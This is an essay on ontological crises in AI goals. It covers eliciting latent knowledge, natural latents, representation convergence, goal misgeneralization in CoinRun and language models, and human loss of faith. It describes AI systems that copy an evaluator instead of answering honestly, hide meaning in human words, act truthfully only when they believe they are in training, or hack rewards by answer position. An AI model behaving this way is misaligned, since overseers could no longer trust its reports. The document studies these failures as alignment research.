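The last failure resembles the way de Blanc's method can swap real and fake diamonds. A reporter can preserve differences between the predictor's states without attaching the right words to them. *ELK contest submission* proposes making the system predict the video from the reporter's answers alone, so that a human simulator would lose information and predict badly. This should help where the lost information affects the video. It would not stop a system from using human words as a private code, and it cannot distinguish a real diamond from a fake if the difference never affects any prediction.

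These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they find one plausible counterexample, because they want a method that would still work for systems much more capable than people. They do not estimate how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator, so a method they reject might still work well in practice.

### An impossibility theorem and newer methods

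Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. They represent the world and the agent's beliefs as causal diagrams, and call an answer honest if it reports the value the agent considers most probable. A "robustly capable" agent is one that acts optimally however the conditions change. They prove two main results about agents that learn from an evaluator's feedback:

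- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent copies the evaluator instead of being honest.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that copies the evaluator.

For example, an engineer might label thousands of pieces of code as correct or faulty without error. A model that learns which code is correct and a model that learns how the engineer would label it then get the same feedback. Their labels differ only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

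The second result means that honesty is not guaranteed, though it could still be likely. The result covers training that does not favor some robustly capable agents over others, so it may not apply to methods that inspect the network's internals. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent use the same variables, so human simulators are possible even without an ontology mismatch. A mismatch adds the problem, raised by Friedl and colleagues, of what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

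When the mismatch runs in the other direction, even a perfect translator can leave out what matters. Suppose a dish contains no Salmonella but does contain a toxin the food inspector has never heard of. If she asks whether it contains Salmonella, an honest system will answer "no". She could protect herself by asking whether anyone who eats the dish will fall ill, because she already has the concept of illness. This works for harms that eventually have effects she understands, provided she asks about those effects and the system has predicted far enough ahead.

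Developers have since tried both feedback and methods that look inside networks. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality, indicating the quality each time, and then asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. Training includes no ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate, and it might extrapolate only to a more careful human. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language without using human labels. Interpreting networks this way would be easier if different learners tended to form the same concepts, as research on "natural latents" suggests they may.

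In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, towards either a solution or a clear account of why the problem is hard. ARC now has the broader aim of finding explanations of how a network produces its behaviour in training and using them to predict when that behaviour will change. An explanation might show, for instance, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. In *Returning to ARC*, from August 2026, Christiano calls it very likely that such explanations exist, but thinks finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%.

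## Whether learned goals survive a change of concepts

De Blanc's agent and Arbital's diamond maker have goals written in terms of one model. People and trained AI systems mostly learn their goals from experience, so there is no written definition for a new model to break. A child learns to love dogs without defining "dog", and still loves them after learning that they are made of cells. A learned goal may therefore survive a change of model that would ruin a written goal. But it is also harder to tell what a learned goal refers to, because nobody defined it.

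### Goals above the level of physics

Demski and Garrabrant give a reason for optimism that goals can survive a change of concepts. Everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models of the world, which contain tables and chairs but not quarks. People don't define their values in terms of the low-level theory, so they can keep those values when physicists replace it. For example, someone who enjoyed warm baths in 1780 could still enjoy them after physicists gave up the caloric theory of heat.

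Demski and Garrabrant add in a footnote that they would also like to know what happens to values if the high-level concepts change radically. This leaves a large gap in the argument, because "pain" and "person" are high-level concepts that a better theory of minds might replace. The argument also assumes that high-level concepts survive changes at lower levels, as "temperature" did, but some, such as "caloric", have not.

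### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another agent's. They imagine two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a hidden variable of their own, which statisticians call a latent variable. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

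- **Mediation:** given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything that connects them.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. We would get the same reading from any sizeable portion of the gas. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing from the exact motions of the molecules in one portion about those in a distant portion.

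Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent Λ is natural, any latent of Bob's that also satisfies mediation determines the value of Λ. In the exact case, redundancy means that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so Bob's latent must fix the value of Λ.

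They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from each one alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are successive tosses of the coin that repeats its previous result with probability 0.9. Alice could explain their connection by the first result and Bob by the second. Both latents satisfy mediation, but they differ one time in ten. The tosses have no exact natural latent, because only a constant can be worked out with certainty from each toss alone, and a constant doesn't explain why the tosses tend to match.

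The theorems tolerate small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first, and two batches of 1,000 tosses. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The side that comes up more often in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch has the same majority about 98% of the time. Given the second batch, the remaining uncertainty about the first majority is 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair toss. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, and the actual figure is about 0.04.

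If a goal refers to a natural latent, a successor theory will contain something that determines whether the agent has achieved the goal. But the theorem requires the two models to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and agents often replace a model because it predicted badly. Wentworth and Lorell therefore claim only that a concept will carry over where the old theory was right. Caloric theorists correctly predicted thermometer readings in mixtures of hot and cold water, which helps to explain why physicists could keep the concept of temperature.

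The theorem also gives no guarantee about the difference between a real diamond and a perfect fake, because no observation reveals that difference. Wentworth and Lorell note that even when a translation exists, agents have to find out which of their words refer to which latents.

### Whether neural networks converge on the same concepts

Wentworth and Lorell think different minds already share many concepts. One of their reasons is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, neural networks converge on a common representation of reality as they improve, even if one network learns from images and another from text.

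The main test uses images and their captions. A vision model turns each image into a point in a high-dimensional space, and a language model does the same with each caption. For each image, researchers find the ten nearest other images and the ten captions nearest to its own caption, then count how many image-caption pairs appear in both lists. Huh and colleagues found more overlap for more capable language models.

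Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity measures exaggerate how alike large networks are. Wider networks look more alike by chance, and deeper ones have more layers in which to search for the best match. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for randomly shuffled pairs. The correction lowered the correlation between similarity and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares all the distances at once, but left it near 0.85 for a measure of the overlap between neighbours. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place near one another, but not in the distances between those things.

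Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) objected in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the original test used only 1,024 pairs. Their two models shared an average of 1.35 of ten nearest neighbours in a collection of that size, but only 0.08 among 15 million pairs. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only similar car, so both models pick it. In a large one, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

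In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that both critiques depend partly on how the researchers measured agreement. The ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest among 1,024, so the larger test makes a finer comparison. If the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection, the overlap stays roughly stable, as Koepke and colleagues also found. The correction for chance can remove a trend because it applies to the best match over all layers. In one family of language models, the correction changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. At fixed layers, the trend kept its direction, so it remains open whether the overall arrangement converges too.

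*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that networks converge "already overwhelming" but says there is no consensus on what they converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of this convergence may come from spurious correlations.

Agreement between models on broad categories suggests that a goal such as looking after dogs could survive a change of concepts, at least in ordinary cases. It helps less with unusual cases, such as whether a wolf hybrid counts as a dog, because these depend on the finer distinctions that the models share least. Even if a trained system has the concept its developers had in mind, its goal may not refer to that concept.

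### Goals that fitted the training equally well

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than its intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using small networks that played simple video games. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they show the mechanism clearly.

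In the game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. In tests with the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same rewards in training, so the data did not favour the first goal over the second.

Another experiment split the goal's colour and shape between two objects. Researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward function had been correct throughout training but did not determine whether colour or shape mattered, so the agent's choice depended on the network's bias towards colour.

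A trained system may not have a single goal. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose its moves and another that estimated how much reward to expect. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. Someone inspecting the agent to find out what it valued could therefore get a different answer from each component.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to seek them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that minimises the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible reward, which gives more weight to rare levels where the two goals call for different behaviour.

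All these remedies need some training levels in which the goals require different actions. Nobody can deliberately supply such levels for a distinction nobody has thought of. Before physicists knew about neutrons, for example, no one could have trained an agent to treat diamonds made of carbon-12 and carbon-14 either differently or alike.

### Recent evidence from language models

Language models can misgeneralize in the same way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A. The model learned to choose answers by position, much as the CoinRun agent learned to go right.

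Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, provide clearer evidence that training examples can leave a value undetermined. They gave two models different sets of documents explaining a model's preferences in cheese. One set attributed the preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other to pro-American values. Both models then trained on identical examples of the preferences, but each generalized towards the value described in its own documents.

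Models also generalize in ways nobody intended. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, trained a model to give outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century in conversations about other subjects, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Its training examples fitted both "use old names for birds" and "it is the 19th century".

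*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to support certain sports teams changed its political answers, for no clear reason. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes experiments that trained models on behaviours such as always mentioning goblins, with a fixed piece of text before every example. How far the behaviour spread to other contexts varied widely depending on that text.

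These results are about preferences and habits of speech more than goals that a model plans to achieve. They still show that developers cannot tell from the training examples what a model has learned to value.

### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for changes so large that concepts which used to be valid no longer are. His proposed remedy, concept extrapolation, is to extend the old concepts safely to the new situation. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested an algorithm for this called ACE on the same game. It works as follows:

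1. The agent trains on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and learns which situations earn a reward.
2. It explores 50 new levels with the coin in random places and stores what it sees. It receives no rewards there.
3. It compares the new data with the old and produces two candidate reward functions. In the experiment, one rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
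4. It shows a person a picture of a high-scoring situation for each candidate, and the person picks the right one.
5. It trains for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

A "prudent" version skips the question and maximises the average of the two functions. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 new levels. The agent in the first row only moves or jumps to the right, and often gets the coin by accident.

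| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always heads right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, prudent version | 65.42% |
| ACE, with a person's choice | 71.70% |

The ACE agent seems to pursue the coin. In one level it turned back for a coin that the standard agent had ignored. But unlike the standard agent, it also practised in the new levels, which may explain some of its advantage. A fairer comparison would give the standard agent the same 100,000 steps of practice, with a reward for going right. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the result is hard for others to check because the algorithm is proprietary.

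The prudent version resembles the cautious policy that Field's account of "mass" suggests. Each helps only when one plan can do well on both readings.

ACE also depends on new data in which the two candidates differ, and on a person being able to see the difference. A person can choose easily from a picture of a coin in the middle of a level, but not from pictures of diamonds made from carbon-12 and carbon-14, which would look the same.

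### Loss of faith and doubts about the self

People have had to reinterpret their goals when their view of the world changed. An encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong calls a believer's loss of faith a clear example of an ontological crisis, because goals that came from the religious view can suddenly seem obsolete. The entry cites no study of how often this happens.

Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, doubts that losing one's faith is a severe ontological crisis, or one at all. Removing gods from an ontology of gods, oneself, other people and "dumb matter" changes it little compared with replacing it with one that contains only particles. Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects loose change around a house. A prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with particle physics, so its utility function no longer applies to anything and the robot crashes.

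According to Wei Dai, people avoid the robot's problem by keeping their everyday ontology and their old values, and using modern physics only where it improves particular predictions. They therefore don't have to decide which movements of particles amount to pain, or which particles make up the person they call "me".

However, the number of things removed from an ontology doesn't reliably indicate how much a person's goals will change. A commenter on the post points out that if someone who cared about God's displeasure above all else stopped believing in God, everything they used to ignore would decide what they do. Suppose a woman visits the sick and keeps the Sabbath, and believes that God commands both. If she lost her faith, she might give up the Sabbath but continue the visits because she also cares about the patients. While she believed, she had both motives for visiting, so nobody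 could tell from her behaviour which one mattered more. Her motives resemble the CoinRun agent's two possible goals.

Another commenter argues that learning that something you value isn't real is much harder to cope with than learning that it isn't fundamental. Someone who learns that apples are made of atoms still has apples to value, but a believer who becomes an atheist has nothing to put in God's place. People may also disagree about which kind of discovery they have made. When faced with evidence that humans are physical systems, some people reject it to protect free will, while others redefine free will so that physical systems can have it.

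Beliefs about the self provide rare systematic evidence. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that personal identity is less deep than we think, and that accepting this should make us less concerned about our own deaths. Shaun Nichols and colleagues tested the idea in 2018 by comparing Tibetan Buddhist monastics, whose tradition denies that there is a lasting self, with lay Buddhists, Hindus and Westerners. The monastics rejected the lasting self most strongly, but they also feared death the most and were the least willing to give up part of their own lives to extend someone else's.

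This fits Wei Dai's account, since the monastics seem to have changed their stated view of the self but not their concern for it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the study compared different groups rather than following people through a change of belief.

Keeping the old concepts works only while they fit the situations people meet. Wei Dai expects trouble if people can one day make copies of themselves or merge into group minds. The label "me" would then fit several people or none, and people could no longer use the old concept to decide whom to protect. Wei Dai also takes seriously the possibility that there is no principled way to translate our values, in which case nihilism might be justified. Bayesian Investor complains in *Ontological Crises* (2018) that discussions usually choose examples where it seems fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. Such examples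 may make reinterpretation look easier than it is.

### The missing experiment

Most of the experiments on trained systems test a change in the distribution of inputs, not a change of ontology. CoinRun's test levels have the same kinds of objects and the same rules as its training levels, but the coin is in a different place. Langosco and colleagues' agents did not learn during these tests, so they could not have acquired new concepts. The maze with the yellow gem comes closest to splitting a concept, but the network could probably already detect colour and shape separately. ACE constructs new candidate goals, but the objects and rules of its world do not change either.

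No published experiment appears to have given a system a learned goal, led it to replace the concepts behind that goal, and observed what it then pursued. The language-model studies change the training examples, the documents a model reads beforehand or the text around a question, but they don't replace the model's account of how the world works. Studies of convergence compare different sets of concepts but don't measure goals. De Blanc's corridor involves a real change of ontology, but the agent's goal is a formula that de Blanc wrote, not one the agent learned.

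One could run such a test in a simulated world where heat behaves like caloric, a fluid that is never created or destroyed. The agent would earn rewards for filling a tank with heat, which it would have to carry from elsewhere. The experimenters would then let it explore, without rewards, a world where friction produces heat. They would examine its internal states to check that it no longer represented heat as a conserved fluid. Finally, they would give it a paddle and see whether it stirred the tank or kept carrying heat from elsewhere.
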